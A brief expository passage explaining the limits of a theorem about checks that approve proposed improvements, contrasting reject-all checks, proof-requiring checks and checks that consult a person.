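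The theorem rules out only a check that accepts every improvement and nothing else. A check that rejects everything never accepts a bad change, and one that requires a mathematical proof of improvement can be just as safe while allowing some progress, though it will reject many real improvements. The theorem also doesn't apply to a check that consults a person, who can use information from outside the loop but may make mistakes.
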